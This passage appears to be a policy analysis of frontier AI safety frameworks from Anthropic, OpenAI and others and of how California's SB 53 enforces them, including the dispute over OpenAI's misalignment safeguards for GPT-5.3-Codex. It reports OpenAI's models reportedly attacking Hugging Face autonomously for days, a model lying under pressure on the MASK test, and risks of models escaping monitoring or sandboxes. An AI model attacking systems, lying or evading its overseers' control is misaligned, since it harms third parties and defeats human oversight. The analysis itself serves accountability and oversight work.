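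Anthropic's current competitor clauses work in the opposite direction, because competitors' behaviour can give Anthropic extra duties. Two clauses in Appendix A of its policy cover "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it must match their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

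The remaining clause covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with careless rivals, which is the situation the company expects. The two duties to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information, and it has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how far behind its competitors are.

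The definition of "highly capable" adds another uncertainty. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety report dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Appendix A refers to individual models, so Anthropic could say it has met the threshold but does not yet have a highly capable model. It would be harder for Anthropic to argue that it will not "imminently develop" one.

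### Goals and practices that Anthropic may change

Anthropic publishes its more ambitious plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls the goals in it "not hard commitments". The company may change them, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it.

A non-binding goal can still be precise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and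 September. Anthropic made that comparison itself, but anyone could have noticed if the deadline had passed without one.

OpenAI's rule against deploying High-capability models until it has "sufficiently minimized" their risks sounds binding, but nobody outside the company can tell what would break it. Campaigners should therefore check separately whether a pledge is precise and whether the company has committed itself to it.

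Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them, but the company reserves the right to change those safeguards. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to "keep our future practices in line with this description" or else to track and report noteworthy changes. If a report said that Anthropic monitored all its internal agents, and the company stopped doing so a week later, it could comply with this clause by disclosing the change in its next report, perhaps six months afterwards. The policy also says Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but the company could meet that standard even if the attempt failed.

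### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Most of the important pledges depend on judgement, and both companies leave the final decision to their executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and so can decide what the policy means while being bound to follow it.

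An exception applies if Anthropic wants to proceed largely because rivals' models are already dangerous and its own would add little risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must then both approve the Risk Report. This makes it harder for executives to use competitors as an excuse, but it does not stop the company from doing so.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. An employee who thought a release was unsafe could therefore appeal to the board's authority, but could not cite a rule requiring the advisers' consent.

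Executives' judgement also affects OpenAI's strictest pledge. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model can reach that level in cybersecurity, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The pledge to halt is the closest thing in OpenAI's framework to Anthropic's old commitment to pause.

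OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the Critical level, what standard its safeguards should meet and whether they meet it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework does not say whether such doubt should trigger the halt. A cautious reader would say it should, since a company that waits for certainty may stop too late, but OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only to a model that has actually reached the level. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted" to reach it, but does not specify them.

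For less dangerous models, the main uncertainty is how well a safeguard has to work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is largely right. OpenAI says its staff will set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives none. If OpenAI published the thresholds before testing began, outsiders could compare them with the results.

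OpenAI's pledge on outside testing is also weaker than Not For Private Gain suggests. OpenAI promises to work with third parties only if it thinks a release "warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". It could release a model without any outside evaluation and say one of these conditions was not met.

Outside reviewers can challenge a company's judgement, but the company may control what they publish. The nonprofit METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, despite its doubts about the research threshold. Those doubts applied to a date one week after July 8, when Anthropic revised the threshold's definition. The revision made clear that the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors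 slowed progress enough to cancel out the gain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to confidential data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

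### Duties that are firm

Anthropic's firmest promises concern what it will publish. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027, and anyone can check without expert help whether Anthropic meets that deadline.

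The policy also requires Anthropic to share the complete report with at least 200 employees and tell the public about every redaction. Anthropic has promised to commission a roughly annual outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. It must publish any new version of the policy, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

Precise duties like these make small failures visible, and those failures can give a company a reason to relax the duties. Anthropic's original policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In an October 2024 review, the company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the safety risk minimal. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests, and concluded that its policies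 needed more flexibility.

OpenAI has fewer firm duties. For major releases, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each type of dangerous capability and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise these "where necessary". It also promises to review its framework at least once a year, which it could do without changing anything or telling the public.

These duties require the companies to disclose information but do not restrict what they build. Anthropic could publish a Risk Report on time, acknowledge that a model poses a significant risk, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and release the model while fully complying with its duty to report.

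### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of three other developers contain similar clauses. SB 53 has come into force since these companies published them, so anyone quoting them should first check for a newer version.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the broadest competitor clause. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's adoption of the framework's procedures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. OpenAI's exception applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model and four further conditions are met. Google's clause has no comparable conditions, so almost any important competitor without a similar policy could give Google a reason to depart from its own. An internal governance body also decides whether the company's case for releasing a dangerous model is adequate.

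Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* put its competitor clause in the definition of critical risk. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, but a model posed such a risk only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own was not unique and that the promise to stop did not apply, so it would not have to announce an exception.

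xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave exact numbers in its *Risk Management Framework*. For example, it would accept the risk of releasing a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. This is much easier to verify than a promise of "appropriate" honesty, but it allows a model to lie in 49% of the tests. A firm pledge can still be far too weak.

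### Which pledges are firm, hedged or reserved

The table marks each pledge by its wording. A pledge is *firm* if an outsider with the relevant records could identify a breach from a date, number or event, without having to question the company's judgement. It is *hedged* if the company has committed to it, but a vague standard or the company's own judgement determines what the company must do. It is *reserved* if the company has said that it may depart from the pledge or does not regard it as binding. The marks do not show whether a court would enforce a pledge or how safe it would make a model.

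| Company and document | Pledge | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Firm | The deadline is easy to check |
| | Disclose every redaction in the public report | Firm | The complete report would reveal any that Anthropic had not disclosed |
| | Keep its biological weapons safeguards at least as robust as they are now | Hedged | Anthropic commits to a minimum, but may change the details and decides how to measure "robust" |
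| | Delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead | Hedged | Anthropic judges the model, the evidence and its lead |
| | Meet its recommendations for the industry | Reserved | It says it cannot commit to them unilaterally |
| | Achieve its Roadmap goals | Reserved | It calls them "not hard commitments" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Halt development of a model with Critical capability | Hedged | OpenAI decides when the halt begins and what standard ends it |
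| | Release a High-capability model only after sufficiently minimising its risks | Hedged | It sets no public level of effectiveness |
| | Have outsiders evaluate its models | Hedged | OpenAI decides whether a release warrants this and whether it is feasible |
| | Keep its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Reserved | It may lower them on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Follow the framework's safety procedures | Reserved | Adoption may depend on what other organisations do |
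| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Stop developing a model with a critical risk it cannot reduce | Hedged | Meta judges the risk, and the model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Release only models that are dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Firm | The limit is a number on a named test, although a very lenient one |

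## How SB 53 enforces a framework, and what ambiguous wording takes away

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA. But the developer still chooses most of what it promises, so SB 53 enforces precise promises much better than vague ones, which also gives companies a reason to make fewer precise promises.

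### What California can punish

The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer for four kinds of failure:

- not publishing, or not sending to the state, a document that the law requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with its own framework.

The duty to comply has no exception for good faith. A developer that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

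The attorney general also has to find out about the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. This is largely true, although developers must supply some of the evidence. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow its framework. If it redacts anything, it must keep the full version for five years. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate.

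### A million dollars per violation

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. SB 53 counts a developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, so even for a developer just over that threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, or 17 and a half hours of sales. The maximum is trivial for the leading developers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the watchdog group the Midas Project, notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year by spring 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

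Repeated violations could cost more. If a developer promised to test every model and released ten without testing them, the attorney general could ask for $10 million. But SB 53 does not explain how to count a continuing failure, so a month without a promised monitor might be one violation or thirty. The law also doesn't provide for a court order to withdraw a model, although it leaves remedies in other laws intact. Developers would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

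### Misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that misled the public would break the law without facing a penalty under that clause.

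The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances, whereas sincerity alone is enough for most opinions under *Omnicare*. Suppose a chief executive announced that the company was following its framework but had not asked the staff who run the tests. A court could find the statement unreasonable even if the executive believed it.

Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary written after Governor Newsom signed the law, disagreed about the effects of this rule. One feared that companies would stop talking about catastrophic risk to avoid making statements that might later look misleading. Others replied that developers still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The rule could therefore make executives more guarded in interviews and blog posts, where they have no duty to say anything, but the company still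 couldn't avoid the subject completely.

### How little a framework has to promise

A framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For outside assessors, it could write "we may consult third parties where appropriate" and then consult nobody without violating its framework.

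This flexibility was deliberate. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten governance principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

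Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argues that the lack of detailed rules is a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, but objects to leaving them to the companies. Gallagher cites accounting, where an independent body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

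The attorney general could argue that SB 53 already sets a minimum standard for frameworks. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a sentence such as "we apply safeguards where appropriate" is hardly a protocol. It also instructs courts to interpret it liberally. A developer would reply that the legislature listed the exact contents of the reports on new models and could have done the same for frameworks. A court would probably reject a framework that left out one of the ten topics, but it probably would not dictate how strict a threshold must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing California in November 2026.

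If the state imposed safety duties directly, a developer could not weaken them by rewording its framework. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the chief executive of an AI control company, who thought the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but also that the safeguards might be necessary.

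### One document for the state and another for the public

The table compares what OpenAI promises in its voluntary Preparedness Framework with what OpenAI promises in the Frontier Governance Framework, its SB 53 framework.

| Situation | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI puts the model in its highest risk tier but does not promise a halt |
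| A model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected systems, and OpenAI uses it widely inside the company | OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions | OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but must publicly acknowledge this | OpenAI does not mention this situation |
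| OpenAI makes a material change to the document | OpenAI does not promise to announce it | OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the voluntary one concerns thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But in the two paragraphs on safety mitigations, OpenAI uses the word "appropriate" four times.

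OpenAI's framework is more definite about procedures and security. For example, it says that OpenAI encrypts its model weights, runs a set of evaluations before deployment, assesses the framework at least once every 12 months, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. If OpenAI ran a covered model without a sandbox, the attorney general could identify a breach. If a model escaped from its sandbox, that would be weaker evidence of a breach, because OpenAI did not promise that its sandboxes would always hold.

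The attorney general might try to enforce the voluntary document too. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and the Preparedness Framework is also a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI would answer that the law requires only one framework, that it has clearly identified that framework, and that California should not punish companies for promising more than the minimum. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger, because developers would have good reason to publish fewer safety policies if every published policy became enforceable.

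The ban on misleading statements is a more promising way to enforce the voluntary promises. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when releasing a model, and it hadn't, that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But if OpenAI abandoned its promise to halt development, the attorney general would have to show that something OpenAI had said about the promise was misleading when it was said.

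Anthropic published its own SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company evaluates models and approaches safeguards. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause from that policy in February 2026. SB 53's duty to comply does not cover promises that Anthropic makes only in the voluntary policy, such as its promise to delay a highly capable model when the company has a clear lead.

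Precise commitments can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a legal penalty would add to the pressure, and a company can relieve it by leaving its most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces.

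### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon accused the company of releasing it without a safeguard that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required.

The disputed rule is in a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability. In the risks column, it warns that this capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), could let a model escape its monitoring and control.

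The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguard. OpenAI replied that the model also had to have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It explained what it had meant and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

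OpenAI also disclosed that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it was not certain that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated cyberattack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.

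OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

### Whether the promise was binding in February

OpenAI could face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking this rule only if the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework at the time. It probably was, because the law had required OpenAI to have a published framework since January 1, and OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May 28. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and OpenAI's reported defence was about what the rule meant.

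This is not conclusive because OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly in February which document it was relying on. Its spokesperson said only that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the model appears to have followed. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a later incident.

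### How a court might read the rule

No court has yet interpreted a framework under SB 53. The GPT-5.3-Codex rule would be a manageable place to start because it is ambiguous, with two fairly clear meanings that a judge can choose between. "Appropriate mitigations" is vague, so a judge would have to invent a standard to enforce it.

OpenAI's best argument is that the table matches safeguards to risks. The table describes the misalignment risk only in combination with long-range autonomy, so a model without that autonomy would not need the safeguard. But OpenAI included other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have included autonomy there too if it had wanted to make it a condition.

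An appendix to the framework also supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists ways for OpenAI to show that it has protected itself against a misaligned model, including evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI had to demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of the safeguard, and could not use it as a reason to skip the safeguard. If OpenAI's reading were correct, there would be little point in listing these evaluations, because the safeguard would never apply to a model without autonomy.

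A judge might also ask how people understood the rule before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, interpreted it much as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably". OpenAI's internal messages would be more revealing. The company's explanation would look like an excuse if staff had planned for the safeguard until it threatened to delay the release, but it would be much more credible if they had always assumed that autonomy was necessary. Unlike the Midas Project, the attorney general could demand those messages.

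If the meaning remained uncertain, the attorney general could ask the judge to borrow a rule from contract law. Under California's Civil Code, courts should, as a last resort, interpret an uncertain contract against the party that caused the uncertainty. A framework is not a contract, but the reasoning fits because OpenAI chose every word. OpenAI would argue that the state should not fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule. People who make that argument usually had no part in writing the rule, so it is less persuasive here.

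The text better supports The Midas Project's reading, but the ambiguity would still help OpenAI. A judge who thought OpenAI had made an honest mistake would probably consider the violation less severe and reduce the penalty. OpenAI could also defend its public statement that it was complying with SB 53 as reasonable and made in good faith, which would defeat a separate claim that it had misled the public. The attorney general might decide that a fine of at most $1 million was not worth the risk of losing the first case under a new law.

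Ambiguity about when a promise applies can weaken even a numerical limit. Gallagher reports that in 2025 xAI said it would not deploy models that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

### The same safeguard in July

The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex resumed after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, reportedly working independently for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical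 was open to dispute, because it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws the models had exploited might not qualify.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level. By then, it had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework, and that document contains neither the promise to halt nor the disputed safeguard. In February, the attorney general could have argued that OpenAI had broken a binding rule, but by July he would first have had to persuade a court that the voluntary document containing them was binding.

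## SB 53's duty to publish and justify revisions

A developer can change its SB 53 framework if it finds a promise in it inconvenient. The law's main check on this is a requirement to disclose important changes to the public. Section 22757.12(b), which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

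### What the duty leaves to the developer

The yearly review is easy to satisfy because a developer can read through its framework, decide that it needs no update and publish nothing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises an assessment at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, but does not promise to publish the result. The first assessment is due by January 1, 2027.

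The 30-day rule requires more, but it governs only how a developer announces a change. The developer may weaken its framework without getting approval or giving advance notice. In *Asmus*, by contrast, the California Supreme Court expected an employer to give reasonable notice before ending a policy.

SB 53 sets no standard that the justification for a revision must meet. A developer could probably comply by writing, "Our competitors do not run this test, so we have stopped running it." A court might reject "we have improved our framework" because it gives no reason for any particular change.

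The justification for a revision has to be honest, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer wrote that it dropped a test because the test no longer worked, when its internal messages showed that the test worked well and was delaying a release. The attorney general could sue over the justification even if the change was lawful.

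Investors can also compare a published justification with the company's other statements. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that telling investors something different from what they wrote in documents produced under AI laws can turn those documents into evidence against them. A developer that had justified removing a safeguard because of its cost would have difficulty credibly telling shareholders that its safeguards were as strong as before.

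The developer may redact the new framework and the justification where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

### Which changes are material

SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material. The attorney general can disagree, but only after finding out about the change.

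A court could borrow the usual legal test for materiality, under which a change is material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The court would then have to decide who counts as that person. Few chatbot users would care how a developer defines an insider threat, but a safety researcher or a state emergency official would. The legislature wrote that it wanted to give both the government and the public timely and accurate information. A sensible test would therefore be whether the change would alter an informed reader's view of the risk or of how the developer will treat some model.

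A developer's own description of a change is not a reliable guide to whether it is material. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its third security level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision", but an informed reader would probably consider it material because it changed which thieves the company had to be able to stop.

In April 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It wrote on its website that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it said again that it did not consider the revision significant, but acknowledged "some substantive changes". If the threshold had been in an SB 53 framework, the company's lawyers would have quoted the website and the state's lawyers the change log.

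Clarifications are also likely to cause disputes. After the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to make its ambiguous rule on misalignment safeguards more explicit. If it made that change in an SB 53 framework, it could say it had only explained what it always meant. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI had removed a safeguard for models without long-range autonomy and must publish a justification.

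A developer could also make several small changes that together weaken its framework substantially. SB 53 does not say whether to judge them separately or together. It also does not require the developer to mark what has changed or keep the old version online, so anyone monitoring a framework should save dated copies of it.

### Releasing a model before publishing the change

Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks before release. In March 2027, the developer drops this promise and releases a model without the test.

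| Date | What the company does | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 (day 0) | It approves a new framework without the promise | The old framework, which still promises outside testing |
| March 11 (day 10) | It releases the model and publishes the transparency report that SB 53 requires | The old framework, and a report that must reveal how far outside evaluators were involved |
| March 31 (day 30) | It publishes the new framework and its justification, on the last day SB 53 allows | The change and the reasons for it |

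SB 53 does not say which version the company had to follow on March 11, and no court has decided the question, so the analysis below is interpretation.

The company would argue that the new version applied from March 1. The law requires publication within 30 days of a modification, which suggests a modification can exist before anyone outside the company has seen it. The company would add that it should not have to pay a penalty for following its current rules.

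The attorney general would argue that the old version applied until the company published its replacement. SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which most naturally means that the developer must comply with the same document it publishes. On this reading, the company has 30 days to publish a change but must keep its existing promises until it does. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own practices while public bodies verify what they say. Those bodies can't verify compliance with a framework that only the company has.

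The wording slightly favours the company, but the law's purpose clearly favours the attorney general, who would have a reasonable chance of winning because courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. A careful company would avoid the problem by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

Even on the company's reading, it would need dated records showing that it changed the framework on March 1. If it approved the change on March 15, the old promise still applied when it released the model, and the amendment would not undo the violation.

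In this example, the company would have to disclose in its transparency report on March 11 that no outside laboratory had tested the model. Anyone who compared the report with the framework on the company's website would see an apparent breach 20 days before the company had to explain the change.

SB 53 doesn't expressly require the report to identify which version of the framework the company followed. But if the company wrote that it "followed our framework", readers would assume it meant the published version. If it had followed a different one, the attorney general could argue that the wording was misleading, and the company would have to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

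Companies can publish this information in a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. If a company later replaces the linked document, readers may see a different text from the one that applied when the model came out. Including the framework's version number and date in the system card would solve this.

Other changes would be harder to spot. If the company had halved the time its own staff spent attacking the model's safeguards, it could write an accurate transparency report without mentioning the reduction. An upgrade to an existing model requires a new report only if the model is "substantially modified", and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides that.

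If the company used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It would still have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The state's public records law does not apply to those summaries, so the public might see nothing about the most dangerous internal models before day 30.

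### When a company's own amendment procedure binds it

Subdivision (a)(6) of SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, including any criteria that trigger an update. Subdivision (a) also requires the developer to comply with its framework, so a developer that writes a strict amendment procedure into the document arguably has a legal duty to follow that procedure.

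For example, a developer might write, "We will publish any change to this framework, including to this paragraph, 60 days before it takes effect." If the developer then weakened a threshold without that notice, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the developer published the new text and a sound justification the next day.

The developer could later remove the 60-day rule, but only with 60 days' notice, because the rule covers changes to itself. If it had promised notice only for "changes to our risk thresholds", it could delete the notice rule and change the thresholds on the same day. Even a rule that covers itself guarantees only one period of notice, but that may be long enough for employees, journalists or legislators to object before a particular release.

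A developer might object that (a)(6) only requires it to describe its approach, and that a description is not a promise. This is convincing if the company wrote that it "generally" consults its board, but much less so if it wrote that it "will" publish changes 60 days in advance, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework and makes no exception for the part about updates.

SB 53 also does not specify whether a change takes effect if the company breaches the procedure for making it. The attorney general could argue that the old promise remained in force, so a company that broke both the promise and the procedure committed two violations. A court might instead accept the new text and penalise only the failure to follow the procedure.

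OpenAI and Anthropic have promised rather different procedures:

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | SB 53 framework |
| Who proposes changes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, several named officers or executive leadership |
| Who approves or oversees them | The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal team oversees the process and presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland |
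| When the public sees the new text | On or before the date it takes effect | Within 30 days of a material update |
| What the company records | The differences from the previous version | The changes and the justification for material updates |

Anthropic's procedure would prevent the problem in the March example, because a new version must be public before it takes effect. But Anthropic promises this in its voluntary policy, so the attorney general would struggle to enforce it. OpenAI put its procedure in the document that California can enforce, but allows itself the full 30 days to publish a revision.

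OpenAI's procedure still gives the attorney general something to enforce. If its legal team raised the threshold for the highest cyber risk tier and never presented the change to the board committee, OpenAI would have broken its framework. However, OpenAI says only that it will present material updates "for oversight", not that the committee must approve them or see them before they take effect.

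OpenAI also promises to keep the framework "up to date with OpenAI's policies and procedures". This promise only requires the document to be accurate, so OpenAI could keep it while weakening its safeguards. If OpenAI stopped encrypting its model weights but left the sentence about encryption in place, it would break both this promise and the one about encryption. It could comply again by restoring the encryption or by deleting the sentence.

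### How the duty would apply to revisions made in 2026

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". About two months later, the company withdrew its commitment to pause.

SB 53's revision duty probably did not apply, because Anthropic had made the commitment in its voluntary policy rather than its SB 53 framework. Anthropic would probably have satisfied the duty anyway. The law forbids a company to abandon a commitment quietly, and Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, along with a post that explained the change in detail.

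Anthropic's formal records were less helpful than the post. The change log's two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. Anthropic's website offers a redline, a copy marked to show every change, for each of the next three versions but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a short, readable list of the commitments it had dropped.

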